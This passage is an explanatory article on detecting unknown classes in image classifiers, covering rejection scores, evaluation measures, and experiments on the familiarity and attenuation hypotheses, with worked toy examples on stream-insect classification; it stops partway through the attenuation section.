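# Detecting unknown classes: the familiarity hypothesis and the attenuation hypothesis

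## Rejecting inputs from classes a classifier has never seen

An image classifier gives each picture one label from a list fixed before training. Engineers train it by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of pictures. In use, the classifier may receive pictures from classes that aren't on the list. Open-set recognition is the problem of correctly labeling inputs from the classes in the training labels (the known classes) while rejecting inputs from every other class (the unknown classes).

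The BugID project encountered the problem of unseen classes when identifying small stream invertebrates, which are a guide to the health of fresh water. Staff netted specimens, photographed them in a laboratory and used a classifier to sort the photographs by genus and species. The system covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency and was right about 90% of the time, according to the conference talk *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021).

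A stream can hold more kinds of animal than the 54 the classifier was trained on. If the net brings up a stonefly of an unlisted species, the classifier still computes 54 numbers and returns the label with the largest. The specimen enters the count under a wrong name, and nothing about the label distinguishes it from a correct one. The 90% accuracy doesn't reflect such errors because it was measured only on the 54 classes. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the premise that only the classes from training will turn up in use.

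One remedy is to add a "none of these" label and train it on pictures of other animals. The tutorial is sceptical because any such collection covers only a small part of what might turn up, but this objection is open to dispute. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) reports some of its best results with this kind of extra class. Adding the class requires collecting the pictures and training the network with them. A postprocessor takes less work because it leaves the trained network unchanged and computes a rejection score from the numbers the network already produces. The two hypotheses are about why postprocessors work and what they miss.

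### From an image to a score

Take a toy network with three classes, stonefly, mayfly and caddisfly, and follow one photograph through it. The early layers turn the pixels into a list of numbers, the feature vector F, which is the output of the layer just before the classification layer. Each entry records how strongly the image triggers some pattern that the network picked up in training. Real feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. This one has four:

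F = (3, 2, 0, 1)

The classification layer holds one weight vector W_j for each class j:

| Class | Weight vector |
|---|---|
| Stonefly | (1, 0.5, −0.5, 0) |
| Mayfly | (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5) |
| Caddisfly | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |

The raw score of a class, its logit, is the dot product of the two vectors plus a constant b_j, the bias:

z_j = W_j · F + b_j

With the biases at zero, the stonefly logit is 3×1 + 2×0.5 + 0×(−0.5) + 1×0 = 4. The same calculation gives 2 for mayfly and 1 for caddisfly, so the classifier predicts "stonefly".

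Multiplying F and W_j entry by entry, without adding the results, gives the Hadamard product H_j, which for stonefly is (3, 1, 0, 0). Its entries sum to the logit, minus the bias if there is one. The fourth feature is 1 in F but 0 in H_j because its stonefly weight is zero. This shrinking of a feature by a weight near zero is called attenuation.

Most classifiers then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

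p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here exp(4), exp(2) and exp(1) are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The probabilities always add up to one, so with three classes the largest is always at least a third, even for a photograph of a bicycle.

Three common rejection scores come straight out of these numbers. The maximum softmax probability, or MSP, is the largest p_j. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the standard baseline in 2017, on the conjecture that a classifier will be unsure about a class absent from its training. MaxLogit is the largest z_j. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, pools all the logits:

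E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Low energy suggests a known class, so it is easier to work with −E, which like the other two is high for inputs that look known. For the photograph, MSP is 0.844, MaxLogit is 4 and −E is log 64.7, or 4.17. Now take another image whose logits are all lower by 3:

| Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | −E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.844 | 4 | 4.17 |
| 1, −1, −2 | 0.844 | 1 | 1.17 |

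Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so MSP is the same for both images, even though every logit is much lower for the second. MaxLogit and energy both reflect this drop. −E equals MaxLogit minus the logarithm of MSP, so −E and MaxLogit are nearly equal when one class dominates and MSP is close to one.

To use any of these scores, an engineer picks a threshold t. The system reports the image's label if the score is at least t, and otherwise reports "unknown". This works only if unknown images score lower than known ones. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) found that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat but did not deal with "fooling images", which are pictures constructed to draw a confident label.

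### New classes and new conditions

Open-set recognition is closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and researchers often test the same scores on both tasks. An OOD detector decides only whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. An open-set recognition system must also identify the class of any input from a known class. In the notation of *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), training labels come from a set C, and test labels come from C or from a set U of unseen classes. The system must return a distribution over the labels in C and a score for whether the input belongs to any class in C.

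The tasks also differ in what counts as new. A mayfly under a yellow lamp may look unlike anything in the training set, but it is still a mayfly, and an open-set system should classify it as one. An OOD detector, however, is right to flag the same picture. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, express the difference with two probabilities, where X is the input and C is its label. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation of label to input, P(C|X), stays the same. The reverse holds in a semantic shift. This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation, because adding pictures of a new species also changes P(X). An experimenter can still keep the camera, lighting and background the same while changing the species.

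Many benchmarks do not separate a change of class from other changes in the images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests usually take their unknown images from a different dataset, so the class and the style of picture change together. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes in its standard version, and tested on Places, a collection of scenes. A good score there may be partly due to the style of the photographs. Open-set tests usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, which reduces this problem, but Vaze and colleagues criticized some of these tests too. In one standard test, a classifier learns four classes from a small-image dataset, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and must then reject images of bees, porcupines and babies from a companion dataset. With only four training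 classes, it is hard to tell whether a detector has responded to a new kind of object or to some low-level difference between the pictures.

Unknown classes also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. To measure the effect, Vaze and colleagues built "easy" and "hard" sets of unknowns. For birds, they used 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and called an unknown species hard when its attributes were close to those of a known one. For ImageNet, they used distances in its category tree. With a standard network and MaxLogit as the score, the chance of ranking a random known image above a random unknown one fell from 88.3% for easy unknowns to 79.3% for hard ones on birds, and from 78.7% to 72.8% on ImageNet. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 had a much smaller effect, lowering that chance by only about 0.6 points.

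Lang and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* to describe how classifiers tend to assign familiar labels with high confidence to novel categories that are very similar to the training categories.

A classifier can fail to reject an unknown image whose features resemble those of a known class, even if a person would not notice the resemblance. RBC Borealis imagines a classifier for jungle, desert and snow scenes that keeps only the average colour of each picture, because green, yellow and white are enough to distinguish the three. Its features for a white house would resemble those for a snow scene. Van den Bergh and colleagues point out that where the features of known and unknown images overlap, no postprocessor can separate the two using a score computed from those features. A rejection can therefore fail either because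 the distinguishing information never reached F or because it reached F but the score did not reflect it.

### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known images the system accepts against the share of unknown images it accepts as the threshold loosens. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

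AUROC takes no account of the labels. A system that accepts a stonefly and calls it a mayfly gets full credit for accepting it. The open-set classification rate curve closes this gap by using two quantities at each threshold t:

CCR(t) = the share of known images that the system accepts and names correctly

FPR(t) = the share of unknown images that the system accepts

AUOSCR is the area under the curve of CCR against FPR. It is also the probability that the classifier labels a random known image correctly and scores it above a random unknown image. AUOSCR therefore can't exceed the classifier's closed-set accuracy, which is its accuracy on known classes when it rejects nothing.

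Six images are enough to show how the two measures differ. Four show known classes, and two show species not on the list. The rows are sorted from highest score to lowest.

| Image | True class | Label from the classifier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stonefly | mayfly (wrong) | 9 |
| 2 | mayfly | mayfly | 8 |
| 3 | caddisfly | stonefly (wrong) | 7 |
| 4 | unknown | stonefly | 6 |
| 5 | caddisfly | caddisfly | 5 |
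| 6 | unknown | mayfly | 2 |

Four known and two unknown images make eight known-unknown pairs. The known image has the higher score in every pair except image 5 with image 4, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Only pairs containing image 2 or image 5 can count toward AUOSCR, because the classifier mislabeled the other two known images. Image 2 scores higher than both unknowns and image 5 scores higher than one, so AUOSCR is 3/8, or 0.375. Swapping the scores of images 4 and 5 would raise AUROC to 1 but AUOSCR only to 0.5, the classifier's accuracy.

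The same thing happens at full scale. On an ImageNet test whose unknown classes had little in common with the known ones, van den Bergh and colleagues measured an AUROC of 98.5% for MaxLogit on an ordinarily trained network. The AUOSCR was 76.8%, just under the closed-set accuracy of 77.4%, so almost all of the shortfall from 100% came from known images assigned to the wrong class. On a harder test, with different known classes and more similar unknowns, AUOSCR was nearly the same at 77.9%, but accuracy was 85.7% and AUROC was only 87.7%. A good part of that shortfall came from unknown images that scored too high. AUOSCR alone doesn't show which kind of error lowered it, which is a reason to read it alongside accuracy and AUROC.

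Neither area commits anyone to a threshold, and a working system needs one. Operational open-set accuracy, OOSA, is a measure for that situation. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, trace it to the case of an engineer who must estimate how accurate a system will be before putting it to use. The engineer chooses t on a separate validation set of known and unknown images, fixes it, and then computes on the test images

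OOSA = α · CCR(t) + (1 − α) · (1 − FPR(t))

where α is the share of test images that are known. With this α, OOSA is just the fraction of all test images that the system handles correctly, by naming a known or rejecting an unknown. If validation had set the threshold for the six images at 6.5, the system would name image 2 correctly and reject images 4 and 6, for an OOSA of 3/6.

OOSA is easy to interpret, but it depends on the proportion of known and unknown images in the test set. If nine test images in ten are known, a classifier with 80% accuracy on known classes that never rejects anything scores 0.72. OOSA also depends on how well the validation unknowns represent the unknowns that come later. Rabinowitz and colleagues nevertheless make it their main measure and warn against relying on AUROC, which they call generally incoherent for comparing algorithms. Part of the trouble with AUROC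 is that it averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use.

### A plain classifier catches up

By 2021 researchers had spent several years building specialized methods for open-set recognition. Some generated fake images to stand in for unknown classes. Others trained a second model to estimate how probable a feature vector was, or learned "reciprocal points", each representing everything outside a given class. Papers typically reported large gains over the MSP baseline.

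Vaze and colleagues tested how much of this was due to the machinery. They trained the MSP baseline and two versions of the reciprocal-point method on the standard small benchmarks, and compared each model's closed-set accuracy with its AUROC. Models that classified known classes more accurately were also better at detecting unknown ones, with a correlation of 0.95. On ImageNet, across several network families, the correlation was 0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones. Among ResNets alone, it was close to perfect. A vision transformer did better than the trend predicted, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly unknown categories.

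They next improved the baseline. They kept the ordinary training objective and the small network used in earlier open-set papers, but trained it for longer, with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and label smoothing, which softens the training targets. Then they replaced MSP with MaxLogit, reasoning that softmax removes much of the information about the size of the features. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the six benchmarks, better training raised the baseline's AUROC from the published 57.7% to 82.7%, and MaxLogit raised it to 83.0%. The better training also raised the leading reciprocal-point method from 78.2% to 82.5%.

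The baseline gained an average of 15.6 points across the six benchmarks. Based on the published figures, about 13.9 of those points came from the training and 1.7 from the change of score. The improved baseline beat the previous best results on four of the benchmarks, and the average difference between it and the retrained reciprocal-point method was 0.03 points. Training an ordinary classifier well would have produced most of what had looked like progress in detecting unknowns.

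Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why accuracy on known classes should help with unknown ones. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual training objective yields a calibrated classifier in the limit of infinite data, so a model with lower test error should be closer to calibrated, and its low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a problem. This argument is incomplete because calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. A network could be perfectly calibrated on all of them and still classify an image of a new species with 99% confidence.

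The paper came out as a preprint in October 2021 and at a conference in 2022. Researchers have reported better results on ImageNet with newer postprocessors than with MaxLogit. The paper left open why the largest logit had matched methods designed to detect unknown classes, even though its weights were trained only to tell known classes apart, with no examples of anything else. Both hypotheses are attempts to explain what in an unknown object affects a logit and what does not.

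*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that methods that use logit-based scores reject an unknown object because it lacks the features of known classes, not because they detect anything new in it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' attenuation hypothesis is that the small weights that help a classifier tell its known classes apart also discard information that would identify unknown inputs. A robust detector should therefore use the features both before and after the class weights act on them.

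## The familiarity hypothesis: scores fall when known features are missing

Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that what they call the standard model of open-set recognition works by "detecting the absence of familiar learned features rather than the presence of novelty". This model is a trained classifier with MaxLogit as its rejection score.

In the toy network with three insect classes, the stonefly photograph had F = (3, 2, 0, 1) and a MaxLogit of 4. Suppose a photograph of an unlisted species gives F = (1, 1, 0, 1). The logits are now 1.5 for stonefly, 1 for mayfly and 0.5 for caddisfly, so MaxLogit falls from 4 to 1.5. The first feature accounts for 2 points of that drop and the second for 0.5. With a threshold of 2.5, the system correctly rejects the image, but only because two features associated with stoneflies are weak.

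The same animal might also have a wing marking that no listed species has, which would be the only visible sign that its species is new. If the marking strongly triggers the fourth feature, so that F = (1, 1, 0, 5), the stonefly logit stays at 1.5 because its fourth weight is zero. The mayfly weight for that feature is 0.5, so the marking raises the mayfly logit to 3 and the system accepts the animal as a mayfly.

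A logit can also fall because of something in the image. The third feature has a stonefly weight of −0.5, so an object that activates it lowers the stonefly logit. If this caused most of the drop on unknown images, the familiarity hypothesis would be in doubt, although the network would still have learned that feature from its known classes. Measurements inside a trained network are needed to determine whether missing or present features cause most of the drop.

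Dietterich and Guyer made such measurements in 2022 on networks that are small by current standards, including a 100-layer DenseNet for tiny images and a 34-layer ResNet for larger ones. Most follow-up work from 2023 and 2024 also used small networks.

In their simplest measurement, they counted the features each image activated. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of very small colour photographs, and kept the other four as unknowns. An image from a known class had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while an image from an unknown class had about 6. This fits the smaller feature magnitude that other researchers had seen in unknown images. With ten known and ten unknown classes from the 100 in CIFAR-100, the unknown images again activated fewer features across thresholds from 0 to 5.

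Dietterich and Guyer also counted contributions, the entries of the Hadamard product H_j for the predicted class. Ignoring their sign, these were also smaller for unknown images. A low count is expected under the hypothesis, but it doesn't show which features are less active. They might be features of the object or of the grass, sky or water around it. The count also doesn't distinguish positive weights from negative ones.

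### Blurring the object

To find out which features matter, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset, using eight of its classes as known and seven as unknown. They compared each feature's activation with and without the blur to get an on-object score, which measures how much the feature depends on the object rather than its surroundings. Some features are more active when the object is visible, and others when it is blurred.

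Combining this with the sign of the last-layer weight gives four types of feature for each class:

| Type | Weight for the class | More active when the object is |
|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | positive | visible |
| Positive absence | positive | blurred |
| Negative presence | negative | visible |
| Negative absence | negative | blurred |

For a class such as "boat", a feature that responds to hulls would be a positive presence feature. A feature for open water might be a positive absence feature, since it also counts toward "boat" but gets stronger when the boat fills less of the picture. A feature for wheels would have a negative weight.

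A logit is a sum over features, so the gap between two logits for the same class can be split exactly among them. Write H_j,i for the i-th entry of the Hadamard product in an unknown image that the network assigns to class j, and H̄_j,i for the typical value of the same entry in known images of that class. The bias is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

z̄_j − z_j = Σ_i (H̄_j,i − H_j,i)

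Each term is the part of the drop due to one feature. Adding up the terms within each of the four types gives four effects, and a positive effect makes the image look more novel.

In image 838, for example, the positive presence effect was 6.232, and the other three effects were 1.114, 0.050 and 0.130. About 83% of the total drop of 7.526 was therefore due to features of the object that normally count in favour of the class but were weak in this image.

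A single image could be unrepresentative, so Dietterich and Guyer ran the decomposition on all 857 unknown images, sorted them by novelty score, and drew a smoothed curve for each effect. They also sorted known and unknown images together by MaxLogit and plotted how accurately the system told the two groups apart along this ordering. The accuracy closely followed the positive presence effect. They concluded that better detection requires features more specific to the known objects, so that unknown objects don't activate them.

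Part of that match is to be expected, because the images were ordered by MaxLogit, and an effect that makes up most of the drop in MaxLogit will tend to vary with anything else that depends on MaxLogit. The size of the effects is stronger evidence. If the network had worked by detecting something foreign in the image, the negative presence effect should have been large.

Ordinary training doesn't uniquely determine the sign of a weight. Adding 1 to the third weight of every class in the toy network would raise all three logits by the same amount for any given image, so the probabilities wouldn't change, but the stonefly weight would go from −0.5 to 0.5. To deal with this, Dietterich and Guyer started training with weights near zero and used weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. For every feature, the weights then added up to almost exactly zero across the classes, so a negative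 weight in their network does lower a class relative to the others. Someone who repeats the decomposition on a downloaded network should first check whether its weights also add up to about zero for each feature.

The detector also performed poorly on these photographs, with an AUROC of only 0.671. The decomposition explains well where the scores came from, but the detector that produced them was often wrong.

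A comparison that Dietterich and Guyer ran for another purpose also supports the hypothesis. DICE, a score that Sun and Li proposed in 2021, sets 90% of the last-layer weights to zero, including every negative weight, and keeps only those with the most positive average contributions. On ImageNet, DICE had an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.818 for MaxLogit with 1,000 easy unknown classes, and 0.733 against 0.732 with 1,000 hard ones. Removing all the evidence against a class barely changed performance. DICE also pools the logits instead of taking the largest, so the comparison changes two things, but the result would be hard to explain if detection depended heavily on negative weights.

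### Hiding known objects and adding classes

If the score depends on familiar features, hiding those features should make a known object look unknown. This was one of three predictions Dietterich and Guyer made. Another was that MaxLogit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all the features without regard to class, and it did on all five of their test sets.

They used the blurred PASCAL photographs to test the effect of hiding an object, treating the blur as extreme occlusion. With every image intact, AUROC was 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). When they blurred the objects in the known images only, AUROC fell to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571), so the system could barely distinguish blurred known objects from unblurred unknown ones.

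The blur could also have lowered the score by being new to the network, which had presumably seen few photographs with one object smeared out. The decomposition makes this less likely, because it showed little sign of scores falling through features that count against a class. A cleaner test would hide the objects behind things common in the training photographs, such as a hedge or a parked car.

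The remaining prediction was that training on extra classes would improve detection of unknown ones. A network that must tell apart more kinds of object needs finer features, which an unknown object should be less likely to trigger by accident. Dietterich and Guyer picked ten CIFAR-100 classes at random as known and ten as unknown. They trained one network on the ten known classes alone and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. At test time they used only the largest logit among the ten known classes, so both networks had the same task. Over five random choices of classes, adding the 80 classes raised the average AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, with standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.04.

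The features did change in the expected direction. Dietterich and Guyer called a feature active if its activation was above a threshold that 40% of all activations exceeded. In the network with ten classes, most of the 384 features were active on between 30% and 50% of the known test images, and none on fewer than 20%. With 90 classes the spread was much wider, and five features were active on 2% of the images or fewer. These look like the predicted specialised features. But 20 features changed in the opposite direction and were active on at least 70% of the images. Dietterich and Guyer leave how the classifier uses them to further study.

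There are two reasons to be careful with this gain of 13 points. The first is that the auxiliary classes come from the same dataset as the unknown ones. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into families of five, and one family consists of bears, leopards, lions, tigers and wolves. If "wolf" was among the unknowns, the network had very probably trained on several of the other four, in pictures of the same size and style. An engineer who doesn't know which unknown classes will appear can't count on having such similar classes to train on.

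The other reason involves the last layer. Training on a picture of a lion raises the lion logit relative to the rest, partly by lowering the logits of the ten known classes. This directly trains the network to give low known-class scores to objects outside the ten. The improvement might come from better features, from this direct training of the scores, or from both. Keeping the features from the 90-class network and retraining only the last layer on the ten known classes would help separate the two explanations. Without that test, the experiment is better evidence for auxiliary training as a technique than for the hypothesis that suggested it.

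### Unknown images with more or less familiar content

The hypothesis also suggests that the more an unknown image has in common with the known classes, the harder it should be to reject. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers two comparisons of this kind in support of the familiarity hypothesis. Their method trains a network on the known classes and an artificial unknown class for each, made by blending images. They measured success with the macro F1 score, which balances missed detections against false ones for each class and averages the results over the classes.

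In the first comparison, the known images were handwritten digits from MNIST. The unknown images were handwritten letters from many alphabets (Omniglot), random noise, or digits laid over noise. The method scored 96.5 with the letters and 99.3 with each of the two noisy sets. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to the pen strokes and shapes that letters share with digits, which make the letters more familiar.

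The digits over noise are harder to reconcile with this explanation. They contain actual digits, so one would expect them to be the most familiar of the three sets. Li and colleagues argue that the noise obscures the shapes. That may be right, but the comparison then depends on how much the noise hides, which they don't measure. A plain softmax classifier gave 59.5 for letters, 64.1 for digits over noise and 82.9 for pure noise. With this classifier, at least, pure noise was easier to detect than digits over noise, as the hypothesis predicts.

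Their second comparison used CIFAR-10 as the known set and two collections of larger photographs as unknowns. Li and colleagues either shrank each photograph to the size of a CIFAR image, which keeps the whole scene, or cut out a piece of that size, which usually breaks the scene up. Whole scenes should look more familiar and be harder to reject. For their own method they were, by a small margin, but their table also includes the plain softmax classifier, and there the order is reversed:

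| Unknown images | Method of Li and colleagues | Plain softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, cut out | 94.7 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet, shrunk | 93.2 | 65.3 |
| LSUN, cut out | 95.1 | 64.2 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 94.5 | 64.7 |

Of the eight methods in that table, four did better on the cut-out pieces and four on the shrunken photographs. Li and colleagues describe the results as completely in accordance with the familiarity hypothesis. That is true of their own method, but not of the plain classifier, which is the closest to the standard model that the hypothesis is about. The two kinds of image also differed in more than the amount of familiar content, because shrinking a photograph makes its edges and textures finer than those of a cut-out piece. A better test would add known content in steps to one set of unknown images.

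*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on a simple gradient. The researchers trained networks on photographs without ink marks to judge whether skin lesions were malignant, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with ink. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't. Most of the 40 methods they examined did worse on artefacts that looked unlike the part of the image the network relied on. They ruled out an accident of the dataset by recolouring the colour charts that appear in some of the photographs.

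Black ink was harder to detect than red, though it should have been easier if unfamiliarity alone made an image easy to reject. A black mark beside a lesion leaves the lesion in full view, so the features that the network uses for its diagnosis may stay the same, whereas red ink could disturb them. On this reading, the finding fits the familiarity hypothesis quite well and fits poorly with the idea that distance from the training images determines what a detector can catch. Anthony and colleagues explain the largest drops more technically, arguing that colour changes lie along directions in which the features already vary a lot, and that the methods with those drops discount such directions. Most of their tests involved stray marks rather than new classes, so they bear on open-set recognition only indirectly.

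### How a familiarity score goes wrong

Some failures follow almost directly from how the score works. For example, a mayfly partly hidden behind a leaf shows fewer of its usual features, so its logit shrinks and the system may report it as unknown. In the blurring experiment, an extreme case of this, a threshold low enough to accept the blurred objects would also have accepted most of the unknown ones.

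The opposite error arises when a known object and an unknown one appear in the same picture. Suppose a stonefly and an unlisted animal are in one photograph. The stonefly activates the stonefly features, MaxLogit is high, and the system reports "stonefly" with no sign that another animal is present. Dietterich and Guyer derive this failure from the hypothesis but don't measure how often it happens. The frequency probably depends on the sizes of the two objects, since many networks average their features over the whole picture, and a small stonefly would then count for less.

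They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each of them. Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, did something similar with models trained on pairs of images and captions. A second model draws a box around each object, each box is scored, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores indicates whether the picture mixes known and unknown objects. If "person" is the only known class, a picture of a person with a pet would produce a large gap, compared with a small one for a person alone. The method found mixed pictures better than the scores they compared it with. However, the model that draws the boxes works from a list of names, so the user must have some idea of what the unknown objects could be.

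Detection can also fail in a third way, when someone deliberately manipulates the image. Tiny changes to its pixels can greatly shift a classifier's output. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that it would be very easy to raise at least one logit and so hide an unknown object. They were less sure that an attacker could lower enough logits to make a known object look unknown. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested both attacks on TinyImageNet with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. On clean images, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 0.83.

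They first assumed an attacker who knows which images show known classes and changes only the ones that need changing. One version of each attack alters the image in a single step and the other refines the change over many steps:

| Attack | AUROC, single step | AUROC, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Lower the scores of known images | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Raise the scores of unknown images | 0.12 | 0.01 |

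An AUROC near zero means that almost every unknown image scores above almost every known one. Raising scores was the more damaging of the two, as Dietterich and Guyer had expected.

When the attacker couldn't tell known images from unknown ones and treated them all alike, trying to lower scores now harmed AUROC more than trying to raise them. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that trying to raise scores increased them for known and unknown images together, which left their order much the same. Trying to lower scores reduced them more for known images than for unknown ones, perhaps because known images had more familiar features to lose.

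AUROC understates how much harm the first of these uninformed attacks would do in use. The single-step attack could push the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores. A system with a threshold fixed on clean images would then accept at least half of all images, and probably far more, regardless of how the scores were ranked. A measure with a fixed threshold, such as OOSA, would reveal this kind of failure.

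Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried to turn the attack into a detector. They tested whether the same manipulation changes MaxLogit differently for known and unknown images, and used the change as a new score. Its AUROC was 0.81, slightly below MaxLogit's 0.83. The two scores were strongly correlated, and for images with the same MaxLogit, the change was about the same whether the class was known or not. The new score seems to have been another way of measuring familiarity.

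These results come from one dataset and one small network, and the figures are for one of the five standard ways of dividing the classes. The attacks also provide little evidence about which explanation of MaxLogit is correct, because ordinary classifiers can be manipulated in similar ways, and a score that did respond to novelty might be just as easy to fool. Enevoldsen and colleagues didn't have such a score to compare.

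### Whether the features hold anything more

The decomposition splits the logit H_j into contributions from each feature, after the class weights have been applied. A feature with a weight of zero therefore contributes zero, no matter how strongly an unknown object activates it. The experiment shows what the MaxLogit score uses, but not what else the feature vector F contains.

The count of active features concerns F, but it doesn't capture which features are active. Two images can each have six active features and have none in common. If an unknown object activated six features that never occur together in any known class, the combination would reveal that the object is unknown, but the count would miss it. This leaves room for the attenuation hypothesis. Rabinowitz and colleagues agree that existing open-set methods rely on familiarity, but they dispute that a detector has to rely on familiarity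 alone.

Dietterich and Guyer lean toward the view that familiarity detection is an inherent consequence of learning features from data that doesn't include the unknown classes. Training rewards a network only for features that help separate the classes it has, so nothing in training leads it to develop a feature that would only be useful for an animal it has never seen. They compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The kittens grew up almost blind to lines in the other direction. When the researchers shook a rod in front of two of them, one cat played with it if it was vertical and the other if it was horizontal.

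The analogy may claim too much, because an image classifier is trained on more than one kind of line. To tell a thousand classes apart, it has to represent many shapes and textures, and an unknown animal is largely made up of shapes and textures that occur elsewhere. Dietterich and Guyer qualify the point with "perhaps", and their auxiliary experiment shows that the range of training classes matters. But even after the network in that experiment had trained on 90 classes, unknown images activated fewer features than known ones.

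Dietterich and Guyer extend the argument to methods that weren't designed to measure familiarity. The reciprocal-point method, for example, pushes the features of known images away from the centre of the feature space and trains against artificial unknowns placed there. They think this only widens the gap between images with strong familiar features and images without them. Similarly, if the features respond only to what is familiar, they expect modest gains from estimating a classifier's uncertainty more carefully, and they expect an ensemble of networks to help much only if the networks learn different features. These are interpretations, and Dietterich and Guyer didn't run the decomposition on these methods.

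They propose adding a separate detector, trained to find "interesting image content" of any kind, that would mark the regions of a picture that seem to contain an object. If the classifier's features responded only weakly in such a region, the system would have grounds to report something new there. A patch of empty sky and an unknown bird may both give low logits, but the detector would mark only the bird as an object. This would also solve the problem of the stonefly photographed with an unlisted animal.

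*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Dietterich supervised, describes a system along these lines for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An existing program called MegaDetector draws a box around each animal, whatever its species, and a classifier computes logits for every box. One of the scores is the average of each box's largest species logit. If a familiar zebra scores 10 and an unlisted animal in the same photograph scores 2, the average is 6. The zebra still raises the score, but it no longer hides the unlisted animal completely.

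The system reached an AUROC of 0.83 for pictures with novel species. It combined several signals, and Tematelewo tuned the combination on examples of other novelties. The thesis doesn't compare this result with that of a score for the whole picture. The system also depends on MegaDetector, the program that draws the boxes. If an animal is so unusual that MegaDetector misses it, it receives no score. The benchmark supplies the boxes, so the thesis doesn't test how often this happens.

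## The attenuation hypothesis: small weights discard useful information

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the familiarity hypothesis as a description of existing scores and ask why those scores respond only to familiar features. They attribute this to the classification layer. The logit for a class must not depend on many of the features that help recognize other classes, so training gives those features weights near zero. If an unknown object is unusual in exactly those features, the logit hardly changes and the system accepts the object.

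### Where small weights come from

Suppose a network sorts stream animals, and one of its features responds to the long tail filaments of mayflies. Under the usual training rule, one image changes the weight of feature i for class j by

ΔW_j,i = η · (y_j − p_j) · F_i

where η is the step size, p_j is the probability the network gives class j, and y_j is 1 if the image shows class j and 0 otherwise. Photographs of water beetles barely activate the filament feature, so F_i is near zero and the beetle weight for filaments doesn't move. Mayfly photographs activate the feature strongly. But once the network gives them almost no chance of being beetles, p_j is near zero, and again the weight doesn't move. Weight decay then shrinks whatever is left.

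Classes that look alike end up with different weights. If the network gives some mayfly photographs a 20% chance of being beetles during training, each of those photographs lowers the beetle weight for filaments, and that weight can end up well below zero. A class should therefore have near-zero weights most often for features of classes that the network never confuses with it.

A weight can also stay small because the feature carries no information about the class. Gravel appears behind both beetles and mayflies, so the increases to its beetle weight from beetle photographs and the decreases from all other photographs roughly cancel.

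### An unknown animal that one logit misses

Suppose the beetle class has weights (1, 0.8, 0.02, 0.01) and no bias. The first two features respond to a beetle's body, the third to tail filaments, and the fourth to the sand cases that caddisflies build. The table compares the average beetle photograph with a photograph of an animal from an unknown class that has a beetle-like body, filaments and a sand case.

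| Image | F | H for "beetle" | Beetle logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average beetle | (3, 2, 0.2, 0.1) | (3, 1.6, 0.004, 0.001) | 4.605 |
| Unlisted animal | (2.6, 2.3, 3, 2.5) | (2.6, 1.84, 0.06, 0.025) | 4.525 |

The logits differ by only 0.08, and ordinary beetle photographs would surely vary by more than that. The filaments and the case make up more than half of the squared length of the unlisted animal's F, but they add only 0.085 to its logit, less than 2% of the total. Because this contribution is positive, the animal's strangest features very slightly raise its beetle logit.

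Cosine similarity makes the difference between F and H easier to see. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The cosine similarity between the unlisted animal and the average beetle is about 0.99 for H and about 0.70 for F.

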